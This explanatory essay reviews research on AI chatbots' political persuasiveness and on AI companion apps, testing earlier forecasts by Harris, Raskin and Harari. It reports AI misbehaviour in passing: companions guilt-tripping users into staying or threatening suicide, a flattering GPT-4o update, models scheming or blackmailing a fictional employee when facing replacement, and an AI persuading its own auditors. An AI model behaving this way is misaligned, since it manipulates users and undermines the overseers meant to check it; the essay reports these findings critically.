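The original article concluded that personalisation (fitting the message to the person) made GPT-4 more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues retreated from that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) after finding a calculation error. The corrected *P* value for the test directly comparing GPT-4 with and without personalisation is 0.07 instead of 0.04, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The benefit may still be real, but the experiment, with 150 debates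 in each group, was too small to establish it. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The persuasion effect was the difference between their average rating and a control group's. A conversation with GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, moved people 41% more than a 200-word message it had written. Between 36% and 42% of a conversation's effect remained a month later.

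Personalisation added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. This counts against Harari's picture of an AI tailoring its message to each listener, although these models were given only participants' questionnaire answers, not what someone might confide to a chatbot over several years.

Raskin's forecast that computing power would decide elections does not fit the results well either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power to train a model adds 1.59 points to its effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had given them different further training. The researchers also made a small, freely available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by selecting its replies. So a richer campaign would have some advantage, but a poor campaign or a fraudster could still obtain a persuasive chatbot.

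Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models eight strategies, and the most persuasive was to provide plenty of evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to be persuasive, while appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. But the models were less accurate when told to use evidence: 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate under that instruction, against 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a model combining every technique would move people by 15.9 points, and that almost 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

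The false claims were apparently a by-product of the models' attempts to persuade. When the team told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model told to keep producing evidence runs out of true facts and starts giving false ones.

The instruction does not make every model more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, used the same wording in an American experiment with 12,988 participants and found that it made OpenAI's GPT-4.1 considerably less persuasive. They also found that chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for in-state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Part of the difference may be due to the longer time people spent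 with the chatbot, which wrote over 600 words in a typical conversation.

### AlphaPersuade

Raskin's most vivid example was AlphaPersuade, a hypothetical AI modelled on AlphaGo, which had improved by playing against itself. Two copies of a model each receive a secret topic and try to get the other to say positive things about it. The copy that succeeds more often wins. To win, a copy has to infer the other's goal and work out how to steer it. Training then makes the winning moves more likely, and the copies play again. Raskin called this "completely possible with today's technology" and said the result would be better at persuasion than any known human.

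The comparison with Go is imperfect because the rules of Go determine who wins, whereas the score in AlphaPersuade depends on another program's output. Millions of rounds could therefore produce a program that is good at manipulating language models but not people. To prevent this, developers need some measure of what changes people's minds.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations with real people to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This added 2.32 points to the effect of freely available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of commercial ones.

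*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to Raskin's design. The persuader model practises on a listener simulated by a language model. Rewarding the persuader only at the end of a conversation would not teach it which remark had worked. So after each turn the researchers use three probes to read the listener's state from the scores it assigns to possible next words, and turn these readings into a reward. The listener never learns, so it does not become harder to persuade, as an opponent in self-play would. The gap between simulated and human listeners also remains.

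### Chatbots against skilled persuaders

Meanwhile, ordinary commercial models had overtaken expert persuaders without any such training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) matched 6,923 people with either an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues. The researchers offered the skilled groups prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows each group's effect on opinions about British policies, in points on a scale from 0 to 100, and AI's lead over that group.

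| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points. No debater or online worker had an estimated effect above the AI average.

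The AI's advantage came from speed. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made it write at the debaters' pace and length, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and the number of checkable claims in its conversations fell from about 37 to 12. But nobody who uses AI to persuade voters has a reason to slow it down. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no connection with whether participants felt the other side had made things up.

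AI was better at raising money too. The team gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

Raskin's forecast of an AI better than any human persuader looks much stronger after this experiment, even though AI became this persuasive without self-play. But the result covers only written conversation between strangers. The debaters could not paste in prepared text, though they could in an ordinary chat. Experienced politicians and salespeople did not take part, and a voter's friend or doctor might have been harder to beat.

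When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to detect. The difference in donations had disappeared.

### From opinions to votes

Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on real elections in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. More than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Smithsonian Magazine. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the average effect at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of support, with about a third remaining a month later. Opponents of the model's candidate moved more than supporters. According to Polskie Radio, the pro-Harris model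 moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. These effects were roughly four times those of video ads in earlier experiments. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

Rand, who helped lead both this study and the 2025 British one, told Scientific American that the findings go against the usual view that political opinions are extremely hard to change. Harari's ban on disguised bots would not have prevented the effect, because the participants knew that an AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

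To estimate roughly how this could affect an election, suppose one campaign gets a tenth of all voters to have such a conversation a month before polling day.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect of one conversation | 3 points | Measured, upper end of the range |
| Share of the effect left after a month | One third | Measured |
| Share of voters who hold the conversation | 10% | Assumption |
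| Votes gained per point of support | 1 percentage point | Assumption |
| Effect of the other side's campaign | None | Assumption |

The campaign's share of the vote rises by 3 × ⅓ × 0.10 = 0.1 percentage points. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the margin moves by 0.2 points. That would fall just short of reversing Joe Biden's 0.24-point win in Georgia in 2020, and well short of reversing Donald Trump's win of about 0.9 points in Wisconsin in 2024. If all the conversations happened on the eve of the election, before the effect faded, the margin would move by 0.6 points, enough to reverse the result in Georgia but not in Wisconsin.

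The assumption about votes is generous. If a Trump supporter's rating of Kamala Harris rises from 10 to 13, the experiment records a shift of three points, but Trump still gets the vote. The assumption about reach is harder to judge. In Georgia, a tenth of the voters is about half a million people, each of whom would have to talk to a campaign's chatbot for six minutes. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. They concluded that chatbots were probably not yet a substantial threat, because campaigns could deliver conventional messages to large numbers of people much more easily. They expected the risk to grow as more people used chatbots.

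The reach of AI persuasion has probably grown already. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that political campaigns and covert influence operations use AI for two-way text conversations with voters. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, which largely solves the problem of reaching them. Whoever controls those chatbots could influence far more voters than a campaign that has to start each conversation itself.

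### Untested conditions

Nobody in these experiments talked to the same persuader for months, as Raskin expected voters to do. Repeated conversations might renew an effect that would otherwise fade, or people might tire of being lectured. A voter who trusts a chatbot as a friend might also be more or less easily persuaded than someone who has just met it.

The participants heard from one persuader at a time, whereas a real campaign exposes voters to rival messages. If both parties used equally good chatbots, much of the effect could cancel out. Opponents could also attack the chatbot's credibility. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it was politically biased.

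The experiments also relied on paid volunteers who had agreed to give their attention. Conversations in the 2026 contest between AI and experts typically lasted 14 minutes, and many voters would quit long before that. People with the least interest in politics may be the easiest to persuade, but they are also among the least likely to start such a conversation.

The claim that AI could gain power through persuasion alone remains almost entirely untested, because people chose what the AI argued for in all these experiments. In Chen and colleagues' August 2025 experiment, the models took the assigned side in every conversation. This is evidence that the models are a powerful tool for whoever instructs them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies behind the models could gain the most, by deciding which positions their models will and won't argue for.

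They also raise the possibility that an AI with aims of its own might persuade the people who audit it. It would need to convince only a few specialists once, not a tenth of the electorate, and the effect would not have to last until polling day. The average shift among paid volunteers is a poor guide to whether an AI could do this.

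## AI companions and the race for intimacy, 2023 to 2026

Harris and Raskin were more worried about chatbots that people already regarded as friends than about unfamiliar ones like those in the political persuasion experiments. Social media companies compete for engagement by choosing what a person sees next, but a chatbot can also answer, remember and be available all night. So they expected companies to compete to supply the chatbot each user felt closest to. Harris's example was Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a best friend. According to The Singju Post's transcript, Raskin said that whichever chatbot had the "primary intimate relationship in your life" would win. He expected companies to use AlphaPersuade in this competition, along with a flirting version he called AlphaFlirt.

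There is now a good deal of evidence for this forecast's first claim, that companies will try to make users attached to their chatbots, but very little for its second, that this attachment will give the companies power over what users believe, buy or vote for.

### Snapchat, Lemoine and Chail

The speakers' demonstration used My AI, a chatbot that Snapchat had launched about a week earlier. Raskin posed as a 13-year-old who had met a man 18 years older on Snapchat. The man was planning a surprise trip out of state over the child's birthday, and they had talked about having sex for the first time. My AI responded positively to the news of the friend and wrote that the trip sounded fun. When Raskin asked how to make the first time special, it advised waiting until ready and practising safe sex, then suggested candles or music.

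The groomer in Raskin's story was the invented man, whom the chatbot failed to recognise as a danger, though Raskin later said that Snapchat could not stop its chatbot from being "persuaded into grooming a child". The test was good evidence that Snap had released a product without checking an obvious risk to teenagers. It was little evidence about intimacy, because My AI didn't court the child or try to prolong the conversation. Only paying subscribers could use My AI at the time of the test, but Snap made it free for everyone the next month.

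Harari applied the argument to politics in his Economist essay. He wrote that the battle for attention was becoming a battle for intimacy, and that intimacy was the most efficient weapon in a contest for minds. His example was the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who had risked a well-paid job for the LaMDA chatbot. Harari asked what else a chatbot could induce people to do.

Lemoine is a weak example of manipulation, since nobody had built LaMDA to win him over. Harari's 2024 essay, which *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (Picciano, 2024) reproduces in full, describes him as a devout Christian who felt a moral duty to protect LaMDA. The essay also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, a 19-year-old who exchanged 5,280 messages with a Replika girlfriend called Sarai. On Christmas Day 2021 he broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow to kill Queen Elizabeth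 II, a plan Sarai had called "very wise". Harari concedes that Chail came up with the idea himself and apparently had mental difficulties before he met the chatbot. Sarai's agreement may still have mattered, because a human girlfriend would probably have argued with him or called the police.

### Loneliness and attachment

Millions of people now use AI for company. *Top 4 Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Davidson, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 72% of American teenagers had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that a third of 2,028 adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. They mostly used general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products sold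 as companions.

Companions can ease loneliness, at least for a while. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day. They felt less lonely over the week, apparently mainly because they felt heard.

Later trials have been less encouraging. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes one in which 296 first-term students were split between three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as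 Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial with 183 people, in which a companion had no more effect on loneliness than word games, and the games were more habit-forming. These results don't necessarily contradict De Freitas's, since a student can feel heard for a quarter of an hour and still have no friends to spend time with.

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a larger trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Loneliness decreased slightly on average, but everyone used the chatbot, so the season could explain the decrease. People who chatted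 longer ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot. However, they chose how long to chat, and becoming lonelier may have made them chat more.

People randomly assigned to the expressive voice spent the most time with the chatbot, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. But at the same level of use, they were less emotionally dependent on it than people who typed.

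Kirk and colleagues tested friendliness more directly. They identified a pattern in a model's internal activity that was associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as showing emotion and taking an interest in the user. They added or subtracted this pattern to make five versions of the model, from cold to effusive. Each of the 2,028 participants talked to one version every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth conversation the gap was only 4 points. Even so, users of the friendlier versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended and were keener to seek AI companionship in future. Their emotional and social health did not improve. The moderately friendly version created the most attachment, while the effusive one put people off.

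This is the best evidence that a developer can make people attached to a chatbot without doing them any good. The trial is also a modest test of whether such relationships change beliefs. Users of the friendlier versions moved 4.9 points towards believing that AI is conscious, which is roughly what Lemoine came to believe. This result falls far short of showing that a companion could change someone's vote.

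In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who were using the chatbots more intensively at the second survey spent less time with other people and had lower wellbeing. The estimated effect on wellbeing through reduced human contact was tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so they cannot tell whether chatbots replaced friends or people who had lost friends turned to chatbots.

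### Companions that discourage goodbyes

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) provides direct evidence that companion apps try to hold on to users. The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers counted replies that pressured the user to stay, such as by using guilt, neediness or a teasing hint of something to come.

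| App | Manipulative replies | Showed adverts | Sold paid extras |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, is the only one of the six that sold nothing, which fits Harris and Raskin's emphasis on business models. But one app is a small comparison group, and Chai showed adverts yet had the lowest rate of the other five. Intent can't be inferred from the replies either, because a model trained on romantic fiction may write a clingy lover without any manager asking for one.

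The tactics keep users in the chat for another minute or so. De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a polite farewell, participants stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds when the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, not enjoyment. Most of those who kept writing repeated that they were leaving. In another experiment, manipulative farewells made people more inclined to give up the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may lose customers.

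Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, found similar behaviour in relationships with real rather than simulated users. They interviewed 16 people who had an AI partner between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chats. Companions begged for love, claimed to need care and pushed unwanted sexual messages. One threatened suicide when its user suggested breaking up. The sample is too small and self-selected to show how common this behaviour is.

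### The flattering GPT-4o

A company can also create false intimacy by accident. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. Users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Such training makes highly rated answers more likely, and people often reward agreement. The new signal weakened an older one that had kept flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the model. Kirk and colleagues found that friendliness is most appealing in the first conversation, which suggests why such a trial misleads.

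When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, some users protested that they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

### Lawsuits and laws

The most serious claims about AI companions come from families of young people who killed themselves. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its characters. She alleged that the company had designed its product to make children dependent on it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In such a ruling, the judge assumes the allegations are true rather than testing them. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle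 with Garcia and several other families, so no trial would decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards to increase engagement. OpenAI denied responsibility that November, saying that Adam had evaded its safeguards and that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. Both accounts are unproven claims from court filings.

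The Center for Humane Technology advised the legal teams in both cases, so its account of them is not independent. Both cases concern harm to vulnerable users, and neither family accuses a company of using a person's attachment to a chatbot to change their political views.

California's companion chatbot law came into force on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit images. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Legislators had dropped an earlier provision against unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, so the law addresses some of the dangers of attachment but does little to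 reduce operators' incentive to create it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on chatbots for children.

Others want rules that go further. *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, calls companion products defective and especially unsuitable for children. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) recommends legislation aimed at design features instead of content, which would come closer to addressing the problem Harris and Raskin described.

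### Competition as the cause

Harris and Raskin were right that AI companions would become common, that users would grow attached and that some products would exploit this. The evidence that competition caused these developments is weaker, though some facts are consistent with a race. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) criticises some of the largest technology companies for now offering companions "cavalierly". Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale.

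But the profit from keeping users explains most of the evidence about as well as competition does. A company without rivals would still want to keep its subscribers, and training on users' approval would still encourage flattery. Replika was selling artificial friendship years before the contest that followed ChatGPT. Companies have also pulled back at times, as when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update and when Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in November 2025. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare similar products facing different numbers of rivals, or see company records of why a feature was added.

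### Harris's wider campaign

Harris has since made companions one part of a much larger argument about AI. In 2023 he had set aside the prospect of AI escaping human control. In his April 2025 TED talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation* (Harris, 2025), he made it one of his main concerns, citing models that lied or schemed when told they would be replaced. He warned that spreading AI's power widely could lead to chaos, through deepfakes, hacking and dangerous biology, while concentrating it in a few companies or states could lead to dystopia. He proposed a "narrow path" between the two, on which power is matched with responsibility.

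His first steps included product liability, protection for whistleblowers and limits on AI companions for children, "so that kids are not manipulated into taking their own lives". He was treating as fact what Garcia had so far only alleged. Harris still saw competition as the root of the problem. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he said that even Anthropic, which wants to be the safe AI company, would lose users, investors and political influence if it fell behind.

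Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* turns this wider case into seven principles, covering safety testing, companies' duty of care, wellbeing, jobs, rights, international limits and the concentration of power. The wellbeing principle restates the race to intimacy: dependent users chat more, which gives companies more data and makes their products more powerful. It calls for tools that strengthen human relationships and for special protection for children. The version on the Center's page about *The AI Doc*, a new documentary featuring its co-founders, goes further and says AI "must not be designed to mimic humanity". The MIT and OpenAI trial gives little support for so broad a rule, since the more human-sounding voice did not make people more dependent than text did.

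The film *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks leading figures in AI whether he should be afraid. Harris, Raskin and Harari all appear. The producers chose the subject after watching "The AI Dilemma", according to Nirit Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt review, *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*.

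Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of giving extreme predictions the same standing as expert knowledge. She also objects that it places Harris between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, although his Center received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The grant was partly for "messaging cohesion" among groups concerned with that risk. Her point about disclosure is fair, but she is less fair when she suggests that Harris opposes using AI against cancer. In the remark she quotes, he said he would not have accepted a cure for his mother if it meant the extinction of humanity a year later.

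Her factual complaints are also mixed. In the film, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research says that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail a fictional employee "on its own". Weiss-Blatt says researchers pressed the model hard and worked through hundreds of prompts to get that result, which viewers needed to know. She also rejects the claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, because consumer, privacy and discrimination laws already apply to AI. But general laws apply to sandwich shops too, and the claim is about checks before a product reaches the public.

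In the comments below her review, Weiss-Blatt acknowledged that the film includes optimists but said that its ending recruits activists. The Center is open about this. Harris told the Associated Press that he hoped the film would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for climate change, and the Center's page invites viewers to join a campaign called the Human Movement. That openness partly answers the charge of hidden advocacy but does not correct the account of the blackmail experiment.
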